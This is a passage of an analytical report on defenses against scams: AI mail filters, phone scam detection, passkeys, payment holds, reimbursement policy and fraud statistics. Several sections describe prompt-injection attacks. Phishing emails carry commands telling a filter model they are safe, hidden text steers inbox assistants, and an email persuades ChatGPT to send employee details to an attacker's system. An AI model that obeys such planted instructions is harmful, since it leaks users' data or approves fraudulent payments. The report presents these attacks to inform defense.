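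Even so, the gap between the first row and the language models is too large for a vendor's optimism to explain. Hasan and colleagues gave the models only the text of each email. A deployed filter also has data on where a message came from and what millions of other recipients did with similar ones.

A language model is therefore more useful after cheaper checks have handled the obvious cases. If one in ten of the remaining messages is malicious, the base rate is the same as in the email test, where 84% of Claude's alarms were right. The share of correct alarms would probably be lower in practice, because the remaining harmless messages look more suspicious than most.

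Vendors that measure each other's filters get conflicting results. Microsoft reports that from February to April 2026 its filter missed 59% fewer serious threats than the next-best product that checks mail before delivery. Its competitor Proofpoint reports that in the median of 696 customer assessments, 27.1% of the threats it blocked had got past Microsoft. Both could be true, because each company counts only the threats it knows about, and neither figure includes scams that everyone missed.

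Proofpoint also estimates that Microsoft's filter misses 408 advanced threats a year for every 1,000 users. At an employer with 18,000 staff, like the San Diego hospital, that would be about 20 a day. Proofpoint competes with Microsoft, so it has reason to make this number large, but even if the true figure were a quarter of that, employees would between them have to recognize several dangerous emails every day.

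### Calls and texts

Phone scams often begin innocently, so a filter that checks only the caller's number may miss them. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* describes software that monitors calls as they happen. If a caller asks for gift cards to complete a delivery, for example, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and shows a warning. The software also warns users about suspicious text exchanges, and they can dismiss the warning or report and block the sender.

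Google designed the detection to protect privacy. The analysis runs on the phone, which does not store or send the audio. Call detection is off by default, beeps during the call so that the other person knows it is on, and never runs on calls with the user's contacts. Text detection is on by default but also skips contacts.

These choices leave gaps. People who would benefit most from call detection may never find the setting. A romance scammer can escape the filter by getting the victim to save the number as a contact or by moving the conversation to another app. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes a newer on-device model for some recent phones that is better at recognizing romance and job scams, which build up slowly. The model would have to warn the victim before they began to treat the scammer as a friend.

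Skipping contacts probably makes the warnings more accurate, however, because scams are far more common among calls from strangers. Suppose one in five such calls is a scam. If a detector caught 90% of scams and wrongly flagged 5% of honest calls, its warnings would be right about 82% of the time. If only one call in 1,000 were a scam, the same detector's warnings would be right less than 2% of the time.

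Google has not given the real rates in either announcement. It says Android protects people from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month, but that figure counts every block and alert, whether correct or not. Google's help page *Use Scam Detection* says the feature is not fully accurate and will miss some scam calls.

The company also describes an IT professional in California who took a call that seemed to come from his bank. The caller knew his name and address. A warning made him hang up and check his bank's app, which showed no fraudulent charge. The vendor chose this success story, so it doesn't show how often warnings work. It does show how a warning can help someone who already knows about scams, by giving them a reason to stop talking and check.

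Researchers have found it difficult to time warnings about scam calls. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proposed using a language model to warn people during a call. *One Size Fits All?* (2025), which reviews this line of work, reports that such models can miss many scams and that faster warnings are less accurate. A real bank employee and a fake one may say the same things in the first minute, and by the time the fake one asks for a security code, the victim may be seconds from reading it out.

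Checking the caller's identity avoids this problem. Google's *Android Security* describes a feature that flags calls that appear to fake a contact's number, if both people use Google's phone app. A related feature warns of callers who impersonate the user's bank. A perfect clone of a daughter's voice would not help a scammer here, since the phone checks where the call comes from, not how it sounds.

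### Why persuasion is harder to filter

A filter can check whether a bank really sent an email that bears its name, without having to evaluate whether the story is convincing. Many other scams have a similar weak point, such as a forged caller ID or a supplier's invoice with the wrong account number. Even a romance scam eventually leads to a request for money.

A one-sided argument may contain no false statements. A chatbot could persuade someone to support a housing policy by listing six real benefits and leaving out the drawbacks. To catch this, a filter would need to identify the omitted facts and determine whether they should have changed the person's mind, and housing experts would disagree about both.

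People disagree about which arguments are manipulative, so engineers would lack reliable examples for training a filter to catch them. If a company trained the filter on readers' complaints instead, it would probably flag opinions those readers dislike. The company also couldn't measure how often the filter blocked fair arguments.

Unlike blocking forged bank messages, blocking political arguments also raises questions of free expression, because people lose the chance to consider those arguments. Whoever ran the filter would gain influence over public debate, and governments would be tempted to use it. Marking messages is less intrusive than blocking them, but in experiments, labeling arguments as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. Showing people the chatbot's instructions did help, but a filter can't do this if it has access only to the conversation.

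Conversations with a chatbot don't pass through any outside filter. They are encrypted between the user's device and the developer's servers, so mail providers and phone companies can't inspect them. The developer can screen its model's replies, but it may also earn money from what the model persuades people to do.

The remaining options for filtering are the phone, the browser or a personal guardian. Each would have to read conversations that some people keep even from their families, and apply someone's standard for which arguments to warn about.

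### Attacks on the filter

A filter that uses a language model has to read the attacker's words, which can include instructions meant to mislead the model. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) found in *Clouding the Mirror* that phishing sites can use this technique, called prompt injection, against models that inspect them, and that extra safeguards reduce the danger.

Crude attempts to manipulate an AI spam filter can backfire. Hasan and colleagues added commands to their 189 polished phishing emails, telling the model in six different ways that the email was safe. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 12.7% of the emails without a command but only 2.9% with one. GPT-4o's misses fell from 4.2% to 1.1%, while Grok-3's rose from none to 1.6%. An honest sender has no reason to give orders to a spam filter, so the commands probably exposed many of these emails as phishing.

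Attackers have also begun to write emails aimed at both a person and an AI assistant. The phishing email that the security firm Barracuda found, sent from a public-sector domain, had visible text and an attachment for the employee. It also had hidden text that could make the assistant summarizing the inbox present the email as legitimate or urgent. In another case that Mascellino describes, an invoice contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority task that changed a supplier's payment details.

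An employee who would distrust a stranger's invoice may well trust the same request in a summary by their own assistant. To check for warning signs, the employee would have to open the original email, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Barracuda, which sells email security, did not say how common these attacks are, but an attacker can add hidden text to an existing phishing email with almost no extra effort.

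### Personal agents

The consequences are greater when the assistant can act. In late 2026, the largest AI companies began to offer agents that run all the time and work across a person's apps. Meta launched Muse on September 8, OpenAI presented Dots later that month, and Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet on October 21, according to *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). On December 2, OpenAI opened Dots to all subscribers to its $20-a-month plan.

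In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot might notice that a television its user bought is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's policy and, once the user approves, start a refund request. This requires access to receipts and accounts, and the Dot has to read messages that anyone can send.

In 2025, outside researchers told OpenAI about an email attack on ChatGPT. The email looked like a note about a company reorganization. It told ChatGPT that it had full authority to retrieve an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance validation system", which the attacker controlled. In testing, the attack worked half the time when a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. The Record describes what seems to be the same attack, which used a flaw OpenAI has since fixed, and says it could also have worked through connected services such as Google Drive.

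The attackers used methods familiar from phishing, such as false authority and plausible office business, but they did not have to fool the user. OpenAI warns that systems that scan incoming text for injections usually miss attacks this developed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on the newer GPT-5.6 still succeeded more often through tools and outside content than through direct messages.

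A public test gives some reason for optimism. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes an open invitation to email an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, some posing as administrators or claiming an emergency, and none succeeded.

The test was easier for the agent than ordinary use would be. Its instructions named the secret file and told it never to reveal the contents, and it was also told not to reply to emails. After about 500 emails, it noted that it was probably part of a security exercise. Irarrázaval found that obvious attacks made it more suspicious of other emails in the same batch, and changed the setup so that it read each email without having seen the others.

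Even if every attempt had been independent, a true success rate of 0.05% would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no success in 6,000 tries. At that rate, an attacker who sent one email to each of a million agents would compromise about 500 of them. Willison (2026), commenting on the test, agrees that training has made these attacks much harder but still advises against using agents where an attack could do irreversible damage.

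The test also cost more than $500 in computing, or about eight cents an email. Czybik and colleagues wrote personalized phishing emails for only three cents each. Cheaper models can do much of the reading, but if someone's agent reads everything with an expensive model, an attacker could run up a large bill for them.

Whether an agent makes its user safer depends on what it does with the attacks it recognizes. Suppose a scam email fools a person 10% of the time and an agent 1% of the time, independently. If the agent only screens mail, the scam has to fool both of them, which happens 0.1% of the time (0.01 × 0.10). If the agent can act but leaves the email in the inbox, the scam has to fool only one of them, which happens 10.9% of the time (1 − 0.99 × 0.90). If the agent can act and also removes the scams it recognizes, the scam has to fool only the agent, which happens 1% of the time, and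 the user's safety depends entirely on how well the developer protected the model.

That 1% could do more harm than the 10% it replaced, because an agent with access to someone's email, files and accounts can do more damage than most single clicks. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) therefore lists a separate check before a Dot acts. ChatGPT has a similar safeguard for when an attack has already fooled the model. If the model is about to send information from a conversation to an outsider, the software either blocks the transfer or shows the user exactly what would be sent and asks for approval. Showing the information is safer than relying on the agent's description, because a fooled agent might describe the transfer as a routine compliance check.

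## Friction in use: passkeys, warnings and payment delays

Friction is a deliberate delay, check or extra step between a person's decision and its effect. Unlike a filter, it can stop an attack that nobody has recognized, but it usually slows honest users down as well. Passkeys largely avoid this problem, since signing in with one is often faster than with a password. A passkey is a login credential tied to the real website, so even someone who completely believes in a fake page can't give it away there.

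### How a passkey defeats a fake login page

A password works for anyone who knows it. A phisher copies a bank's login page, waits for a customer to type the password there, and enters it on the real page. If the bank also texts the customer a code, the fake page can collect the code too and pass it on within seconds.

A passkey replaces the shared secret with a pair of digital keys. Singapore introduced passkeys in July 2026 for Singpass, the digital identity residents use for government and private services. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) explains how they work. When a user creates a passkey, the phone generates a private key, which never leaves the device, and a matching public key, which it registers with Singpass. At each login, the site sends the phone a new random number. The user unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face or passcode,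 and the phone signs the number with the private key. The site then checks the signature with the public key.

Suppose the user opens a fake page whose address differs from the real one by a letter. The browser sends the page's address to the phone, which finds no passkey for it and signs nothing, even if the user believes the page is real. The phisher can forward a number from the real site, but the browser will still report the fake address. A signature also covers the address where the user made it, so the real site would reject one made anywhere else. A caller can't talk the user into reading out the private key either, because the user has never seen it.

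Unlike a security lesson, a passkey protects users without relying on their memory or attention. Passkeys spread more slowly than a retrained model, however, because each site has to support them and each user has to create one.

### Google's figures from 2019

The best-known field evidence, Google's *New research* (2019), predates passkeys. It describes a year-long study of account hijacking that covered 350,000 attempts on 1.2 million users, according to TechSpot's *Google study shows the importance of recovery phone numbers*. When a login looked suspicious, Google asked for extra proof of identity.

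| Extra proof | Automated attacks stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Questions such as where the user last signed in stopped as little as 10% of phishing, since a phisher can put the same question on a fake page. No one who relied only on security keys, small devices that check the website's address as passkeys do, fell victim to targeted phishing. Google did not say how many such users there were, and people who buy a security key are probably more careful than most, so the way the keys work is a better reason to trust them than the absence of victims.

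The study also shows why Google asked for extra proof only at some logins. In one experiment, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when asked, and 34% could not remember their secondary email address, so requiring either check at every login would lock out about a third of honest users.

### Adoption in 2026 and the ways around

About 5 billion passkeys are in use, according to *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) from the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes them. In the alliance's online survey of 11,000 people in ten countries, 75% had turned on a passkey for at least some accounts, and 49% said they used passkeys whenever possible or most of the time. Records from large online services suggest lower use. In October 2025, 36% of their accounts had a passkey and 26% of sign-ins used one, according to the FIDO Alliance (2025).

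In January 2025, *Passkeys not perfect getting better*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called for faster progress on passkeys so that the agency could recommend them with confidence. By April 2026, the NCSC's *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* was recommending passkeys wherever a service supports them.

Many employers have introduced passkeys without giving up passwords. In a FIDO Alliance survey of 1,400 managers at larger organizations, 68% said their organization had deployed passkeys or was deploying or testing them. But 57% said their staff mostly signed in by a method a phisher could defeat, usually a password with a code or phone prompt. Only 32% of the organizations that had begun a rollout reported fewer phishing incidents so far.

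An account that still accepts a password or a texted code can be phished through that method. Singpass, for example, has kept its older login methods so that nobody loses access. An attacker can use a fake page to tell users that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for a code instead.

Account recovery has the same weakness. People lose phones, so every service needs a way to let them back in, and an attacker can pretend to be a customer who has lost one. Some employers let a manager or colleague vouch for an employee who is locked out, which gives the attacker someone to persuade. In the survey, 89% of organizations were confident that they could restore access after an employee lost a passkey, but that figure doesn't measure how well they would turn away an impostor.

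Attackers can also wait until the user has signed in. The website then gives the browser a temporary token so that the user doesn't have to sign in again for each page, and malicious software can copy the token. To install that software, an attacker may persuade the user to run a command that supposedly fixes a computer problem.

The simplest way around a passkey is to persuade the account's owner to send the money. In the first half of 2026, victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in Singapore. Phishing losses there fell from S$30.0 million in the first half of 2025 to S$9.6 million in the first half of 2026, but Singpass passkeys cannot have caused the drop because they launched the day after that period ended.

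### Browser warnings

On sites without passkeys, a browser warning is often the last defense before someone types a password. *Alice in Warningland* (2013), by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, measured how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People clicked through 9% of Firefox's phishing warnings and 18% of Chrome's. They clicked through warnings about a site's security certificate much more often, 33% of the time in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

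In these figures, people mostly obeyed the phishing warnings, which were usually right, and often ignored the certificate warnings, nearly all of which were false alarms when Herley examined them in 2009. Repetition may explain part of the gap between the browsers, because Firefox remembered by default that a user had accepted a certificate, while Chrome showed the same warning at the next visit.

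People quickly stop paying attention to repeated warnings. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Bonnie Anderson and colleagues at Brigham Young University scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply the second time someone saw a warning. Warnings whose appearance kept changing held attention better. But varying the appearance only slows the loss of attention, and a browser maker can do more by showing fewer false alarms.

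*Improving SSL Warnings* (2015) describes how Felt and colleagues at Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. They wanted people to understand the danger and, by their own account, failed. But they got nearly 30% more of all users to stay safe by making the safe choice a bright button and hiding the way past the warning behind a less obvious link. Warning designers can therefore change what people do without much improving what they understand, but a scammer on the phone can tell the victim where the hidden link is.

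These measurements are more than ten years old, and browsers have changed a lot since. The pattern probably still holds, because it depends on how often warnings are accurate rather than on any particular design.

### Checking the payee's name

Bank transfers used to go to whatever account number the customer entered, even if the name was wrong. British banks now compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account and show the result before the customer pays. The largest banks began introducing this check, called Confirmation of Payee, in 2020, and it soon covered about 90% of transactions on the main payment systems, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026).

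A name check works well against a forged invoice, where the customer thinks the money is going to a known supplier. It works less well when the scammer has prepared the victim for a mismatch, for instance by saying that the payment goes through an agent. It also depends on the displayed names being accurate. Singapore's PayNow transfer service used to let customers choose a nickname, and scammers chose the names of real people and organizations. Banks there ended the feature for retail customers in June 2026.

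### Holds, cooling-off periods and locks

British regulations that took effect on October 30, 2024 let a bank hold a payment for up to 72 hours beyond the usual deadline while it investigates, if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The delay matters because stolen money is hard to get back. Frontier Economics found that British banks have recovered only 16% of the value of the reimbursable scam payments they sent.

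Singapore's major banks use a simpler trigger. Since October 15, 2025, they have held or rejected digital transfers from accounts holding at least S$50,000 if the transfers would move more than half the balance within a day, according to Fintech News Singapore. The hold lasts 24 hours. Customers can't avoid it by approving a recipient in advance, although regular payments and recognized bills are exempt, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs on banks' enhanced fraud surveillance safeguards against rapid account draining* (2025). If customers could switch the hold off, a scammer could talk them through doing so.

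Other delays apply before any payment. Banks in Singapore must impose 12 hours of restrictions after a customer activates a digital security token, the app feature that approves transactions, according to CNA's *Banks could hold or stop transfers to fight fraud*. Several also make customers wait after raising a transfer limit or changing their contact details. A scammer who has taken over an account usually needs to do one of these things first.

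This protection also delays honest customers' payments. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 Oct 2025* (2025) advised people to plan ahead for share purchases and other urgent payments, because a delay could lead to fees. Some customers complained that banks were holding transfers to the customers' own accounts at other banks, which happens because one bank can't verify who owns an account at another. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) acknowledges that a substantial number of the transfers banks flag turn out to be legitimate.

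Whether a hold is worthwhile depends on how often it is right and how often it changes the outcome. Let *q* be the share of held payments that are scams, *s* the share of those that the hold stops, *L* the average loss and *c* the cost of the delay to an honest customer. The hold does more good than harm when

*q* × *s* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *c*.

Suppose 5% of held payments are scams, the hold stops one in five of them and the average loss is S$10,000. Each hold then prevents S$100 of loss on average, so it is worthwhile if the delay costs an honest customer less than about S$105. Most people would accept a day's wait for S$105, but someone about to lose a home purchase over the delay would not. The same hold on S$200 payments would be worthwhile only if the delay cost less than about S$2, which is a good reason to reserve holds for large sums.

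Customers can also impose friction on themselves. Singapore's Money Lock lets them set savings aside so that nobody can transfer the money digitally. By the end of June 2026, about 589,000 customers had locked up nearly S$49 billion, averaging roughly S$83,000 each. No fraud involving locked money was reported in the first months, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Over 61,000 Singaporeans utilise Money Lock, safeguarding over S$5.4 billion*. People who lock their savings are probably cautious already, but the lock itself should work well against a thief who has taken over the account. It works less well against a scammer who can persuade the owner to unlock the money.

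### Victims who don't want to be stopped

Warnings and delays rely on the customer to reconsider. Many victims don't, because the scammer has already explained the warning away. In a common scam in Singapore, a caller posing as a government official accuses the victim of money laundering and says the money must go to a "safety account" for protection or investigation. A victim who believes this will see the transfer as the safe choice and the bank's questions as an obstacle. The scammer may also be on the line, ready to supply an answer to each question.

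In a romance or investment scam, the bank's warning reaches a customer who has had weeks of friendly conversation with the scammer. To accept the warning, the customer would have to admit that the relationship was false and the money already sent was gone. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* mentions a 64-year-old woman who gave S$400,000 to a supposed lover. British banks have set up specialist teams to talk to customers who still believe the scammer, which staff call "breaking the spell".

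Singapore decided that talking to scam victims was sometimes not enough. Its Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 1, 2025, lets the police order banks to restrict the accounts of people who insist, despite the evidence, that they are not being scammed, as The Star's *Tough love to protect scam victims* (2024) explained when the bill was introduced. An order blocks transfers, cash machine withdrawals and credit for up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times.

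The police have used this power rarely. They had issued 12 orders by mid-February 2026 and 18 by the end of June. Of the first 12, the police lifted one because the person no longer seemed at risk, two expired when they could no longer be extended, and nine were still in force, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Ten of the 12 people asked for money for daily expenses, and the police approved all ten requests. The government has put aside alternatives such as a daily spending limit because banks would need to make major system changes.

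An order stops payments but does not change what the victim believes. If the two people whose orders ran out still believed the scammer after six months without access to their money, the scammer could have resumed the day the orders ended. The ministry did not report what happened to the two people.

### Losses in Singapore before and after

Scam losses in Singapore fell 17.9%, from S$500.2 million in the first half of 2025 to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026, and cases fell 14.4%. Singapore recorded roughly 34,000 scam cases in the Act's first year, and the police issued about one order for every 1,900 of them, so the Act can explain very little of the decline.

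The 24-hour holds are a more plausible cause because they cover far more people, but much else changed at about the same time. The government ordered Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation. The police restricted more than 2,900 people and companies that had lent scammers bank accounts or phone lines. They also blocked 72% more scam websites than a year earlier, and courts began sentencing scammers to caning. No official study has tried to separate these effects.

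Most of the improvement also seems to have come early. Subtracting first-half losses from the full-year total in The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026) leaves about S$413 million for the second half of 2025, almost the same as in the following six months. The comparison is rough because police revise their figures as victims come forward.

Scammers have meanwhile moved to payments that banks cannot delay. In at least 131 cases in 2025, victims bought gold bars and handed them over in person. Victims have also handed over cash and luxury watches, and police now work with gold dealers as well as bank staff to spot people being scammed. Losses to business email scams, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or an executive, nearly tripled to S$57.3 million.

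### Making banks pay

Banks choose how much friction to impose, and they have more reason to impose it when they bear the loss. Since October 7, 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse most consumers whom a scammer deceives into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Firms can deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who were grossly careless, but neither exception applies to people whose vulnerability kept them from protecting themselves.

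Making the receiving firm pay was the larger change. Many of Britain's biggest banks had already reimbursed their own customers under a voluntary code, but hardly any firm had paid when a scammer used one of its accounts to collect the money. A firm that opened accounts with few checks could leave others to bear the losses, which is the externality that Herley described.

Frontier Economics evaluated the policy's first year for the Payment Systems Regulator, which had introduced it. The consultancy dated each scam by the date of the payment and counted only those reported within six months.

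| | April to December 2023 | First year of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scam losses per £1 million transferred | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | about 39,600 | about 34,700 |
| Share of losses reimbursed | 54% | 65% |

After seasonal adjustment, the value of scams was about 21% lower than before, or £73 million a year. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* attributes this fall to the policy, but the evaluation itself concludes only that the policy was at least part of the cause. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. The power to delay suspicious payments also began three weeks after the reimbursement rule, and more firms adopted the payee name check in the same month.

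The best evidence that liability mattered comes from differences between firms. The five firms whose accounts had received the most scam money, relative to their size, cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. That fits the incentives, since the worst firms had the most to lose. Some of their improvement would have happened anyway, because firms with an unusually bad year tend to do better the next. But managers told the evaluators that liability had changed their plans. At one firm that had not joined the voluntary code, liability led the chief executive to review the firm's defenses, and the firm then added payment holds, new detection models and clearer warnings. Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

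There is little sign so far that customers have become careless because they expect a refund, as critics had feared. Firms refused only about 3% of claims for lack of care, although some said carelessness was hard to prove. In a survey in January 2025, only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, so most could hardly have relied on it.

Some of the fraud moved to international transfers, which the rule does not cover. Losses on these rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The policy also costs firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year in prevention and paperwork. Subtracting this from the £73 million leaves a gain of £17 million to £29 million. If the policy caused the whole rise in international scams, and if scams that victims have yet to report fell as much as the others, the result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. These figures leave out the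 distress that prevented scams would have caused. They also rest on the assumption that fraud would have stayed level without the policy, which seems optimistic now that scammers have AI. I think the policy has probably been worth its cost, but by a modest margin.

A customer's chance of a refund still depends heavily on the firm. Reimbursement ranged from 21% to 94% of losses across firms, partly because they record claims differently. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) puts the overall rate higher, at 88%, or £316 million over 18 months, because it excludes claims that firms judged ineligible. The regulator planned to begin a formal consultation on changes in December 2026 (*APP scams policy roadmap*, 2026).

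Banks see only the last step of a scam. In Singapore, 89% of scams in early 2026 began on an online platform, and British banks complain that social media and phone companies have no comparable duty to pay. Australia plans to make such companies share responsibility with banks. In May 2026 the government named banks, phone companies and major digital platforms as the first businesses under its Scams Prevention Framework, according to the Australian Treasury (2026). Most of the duties start on March 31, 2027, according to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*, so there are no results yet. Companies that fail to act against scams could face penalties of up to A$50 million per violation and lawsuits from victims. Under draft rules, victims would also get refunds for verified losses under A$3,000 without a full investigation, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026).

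### Friction against persuasive AI

A bank can hold a transfer without knowing who persuaded the customer to make it, so holds should work as well against a chatbot as against a human scammer. They can also help when a planted email has tricked someone's AI agent into making a payment, because the user has a day to notice it. A passkey would not help in that case if the agent had already signed in.

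One proposal is to add friction to the conversation itself by limiting how long people can talk with a chatbot. Since August 2025 ChatGPT has suggested breaks during long sessions, but users can ignore them. Even a limit of one reply would remove less than a third of the persuasive effect, since a single message from GPT-4o had about 71% of the effect of a conversation in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A limit might do more against companionship that builds over weeks, which that study did not examine. Making the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person would also make it less persuasive, as the contest with elite debaters showed.

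Another possible defense is a pause between the conversation and an important decision. The persuasion would not fade much in a day. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions lasted a month, and if the effect faded at a steady rate, 97% of it would be left after one day (0.4^(1/30) ≈ 0.97). It may well fade faster at first, but a pause mainly helps people who use it to look something up or talk to someone else.

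Small obstacles seem to do little by themselves. In the petition experiments, AI got many more people to sign even though they had to sign on a separate website. In the test of the barking dog, there was no sign that requiring a written answer before the chat could continue protected people better than a question they could dismiss.

Requiring a second person's approval is more promising, because that person has not spent an hour with the persuader. In 2026, Singapore's national pension fund introduced a mild version, which lets members name up to two trusted people who receive copies of notices about important transactions but can't block the transactions. Nobody seems to have tested either notification or approval against a persuasive AI. A simple trial could give people real money to invest after talking with a manipulative adviser, and require half of them to explain their choice to a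 friend before investing.

Requiring a second person's approval suits a large transfer or a change to a will. If the same rule applied to opinions, people would need permission to change their minds. Even a voluntary pause can't make someone reconsider a belief that leads to no particular transaction. The choice of the second person also matters, since relatives commit financial abuse too. Account holders should be able to choose and replace that person, perhaps with a waiting period so that a scammer can't have the person removed during a single call.

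## Records of incidents and losses

Police, banks and security companies publish yearly records of attacks on real victims. They include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, and the latest full-year records end in 2025, before the largest AI companies launched personal agents. In these records, attackers now get into organizations through software flaws more often than through deception, but victims report losing far more money to deception.

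### How attackers get into organizations

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches (cases where someone obtained data without permission) from November 2024 to October 2025. Almost a hundred organizations, including police forces and insurers, contributed data. Two security companies also publish records of the break-ins they investigate for clients. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, and Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) draws on 661 cases, mostly at organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees.

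| How the attack began | Verizon | Mandiant | Sophos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 31% | 32% | 16% |
| Deception of a person | 22% | 17% | 6% |
| Stolen login details | 13% | 9% | 42% |

Verizon's figure for deception combines phishing (16%) with pretexting (6%), in which the attacker wins someone's trust with an invented story, often by phone. Mandiant's figure combines phishing by phone (11%) with phishing by email (6%). The remaining attacks began in other ways, such as guessing a password or bribing an employee.

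A year earlier, software flaws accounted for only 20% of the breaches Verizon studied, while phishing's share has stayed at 16%. In Mandiant's cases, email phishing fell from 22% in 2022 to 6% in 2025, and software flaws have been the most common way in for six years. These trends are evidence against the idea that software gets fixed while people remain the weak point. Patching has also fallen further behind, with Verizon finding that organizations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that a US government list identifies as exploited by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier.

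Phishing's share of break-ins can fall without people becoming harder to fool. Suppose 16 of 100 break-ins begin with phishing and 20 with software flaws. If the software break-ins double and nothing else changes, phishing's share drops from 16% to 13%. A single flaw can also lead to many break-ins, as Mandiant saw when extortionists stole documents from several organizations that used the same Oracle business software. Verizon collected more of its data in bulk from large extortion campaigns this year, which may have raised the share of software flaws.

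Some attackers have moved from email to the phone, where mail filters can't stop them. In one campaign that Mandiant tracked, callers pretended to be employees and asked help desks to reset the employees' passwords and change their login checks. Attackers got in through phone calls in 23% of the cloud break-ins that Mandiant investigated, compared with 6% through software flaws, according to SecurityWeek.

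Sophos' figures look different partly because its investigators often can't tell how a login was stolen. In 42% of cases, they knew only that the attacker had a stolen login. Some of these logins probably came from phishing and others from malicious software or leaked databases. If all of them had come from phishing, deception would account for 48% of Sophos' cases instead of 6%.

The ranking can also change within months. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research team, found that phishing was again the most common way attackers gained access in early 2026, accounting for over a third of the cases where the team could identify the method. Software flaws had been the most common in late 2025.

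### Losses from fraud

Victims reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime center in 2025, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). That was five times as much as in 2020. Complaints rose only 27% over the same period, to about 1 million, so the average loss per complaint roughly quadrupled, to about $20,700.

Fake investments accounted for $8.6 billion of the total, and email fraud against businesses for $3.0 billion. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, accounted for only $32 million. But the FBI warns that the ransomware figure leaves out lost business and repair costs, and that some victims report no loss. The gap in losses between deception and technical attacks is therefore smaller than these figures suggest, though probably still large for individuals.

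Phishing was the most common complaint, but reported losses averaged about $1,100, compared with about $118,500 for investment fraud. The FBI assigns each complaint a single type of crime, so a phishing message that led to a fake investment may count only as investment fraud.

British banks distinguish between payments a criminal made and payments a criminal tricked the victim into making. The table shows losses reported in the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* by UK Finance, the banks' trade association.

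| Who made the payment | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | £421m | £583m | £485m | £460m | £484m | £576m |
| A criminal | £784m | £730m | £727m | £709m | £744m | £703m |

Losses on payments that victims made themselves rose 19% in 2025. The whole increase came from scams in which the victim meant to pay the person who received the money, such as those involving fake investments, goods or romances. Losses from these scams rose 35% to £437 million. Scams in which a criminal poses as a bank, an executive or a known supplier to divert a payment fell from over half of losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025.

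The banks' payee name check helps against a false supplier but not against a false investment. UK Finance notes that people who believe in an investment are likely to pay despite warnings. People seem worst protected when the defense requires them to stop believing a persuasive story.

Some of the 19% rise in 2025 may come from older payments, because UK Finance counts a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, which can be years after the payment for an investment or romance scam. Frontier Economics left out scams reported more than six months after the payment, so the rise doesn't necessarily contradict its finding that scam losses fell after Britain made banks reimburse victims.

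### AI's part in fraud

The FBI recorded $893 million in AI-related losses for 2025, about 4% of all reported losses. A complaint counts as "AI related" if it contains any reference to AI. The total could therefore include losses from fake investments in AI companies even if the scammers used no AI, and it misses victims who didn't know that AI had written the messages they received. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realize how far AI may have been involved.

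Investment scams make up $632 million of the AI-related losses. Fake emergency calls, in which a scammer may clone a relative's voice, cost victims just over $5 million. The breakdown by crime covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints and $799 million of the losses.

The Consumer Federation of America put the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's figure, as are the federation's estimates for all online crime and for cryptocurrency. The federation therefore seems to have multiplied everything by the same factor to allow for unreported crime, so its AI figure adds no separate evidence about how often criminals use AI.

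Investigators can rarely prove that attackers used AI. Sophos verified only one instance in its year of casework, a deepfake video that the target promptly reported, but the company considers proving that AI wrote a phishing email nearly impossible. Mandiant found attackers using AI more, especially early in an attack, but does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

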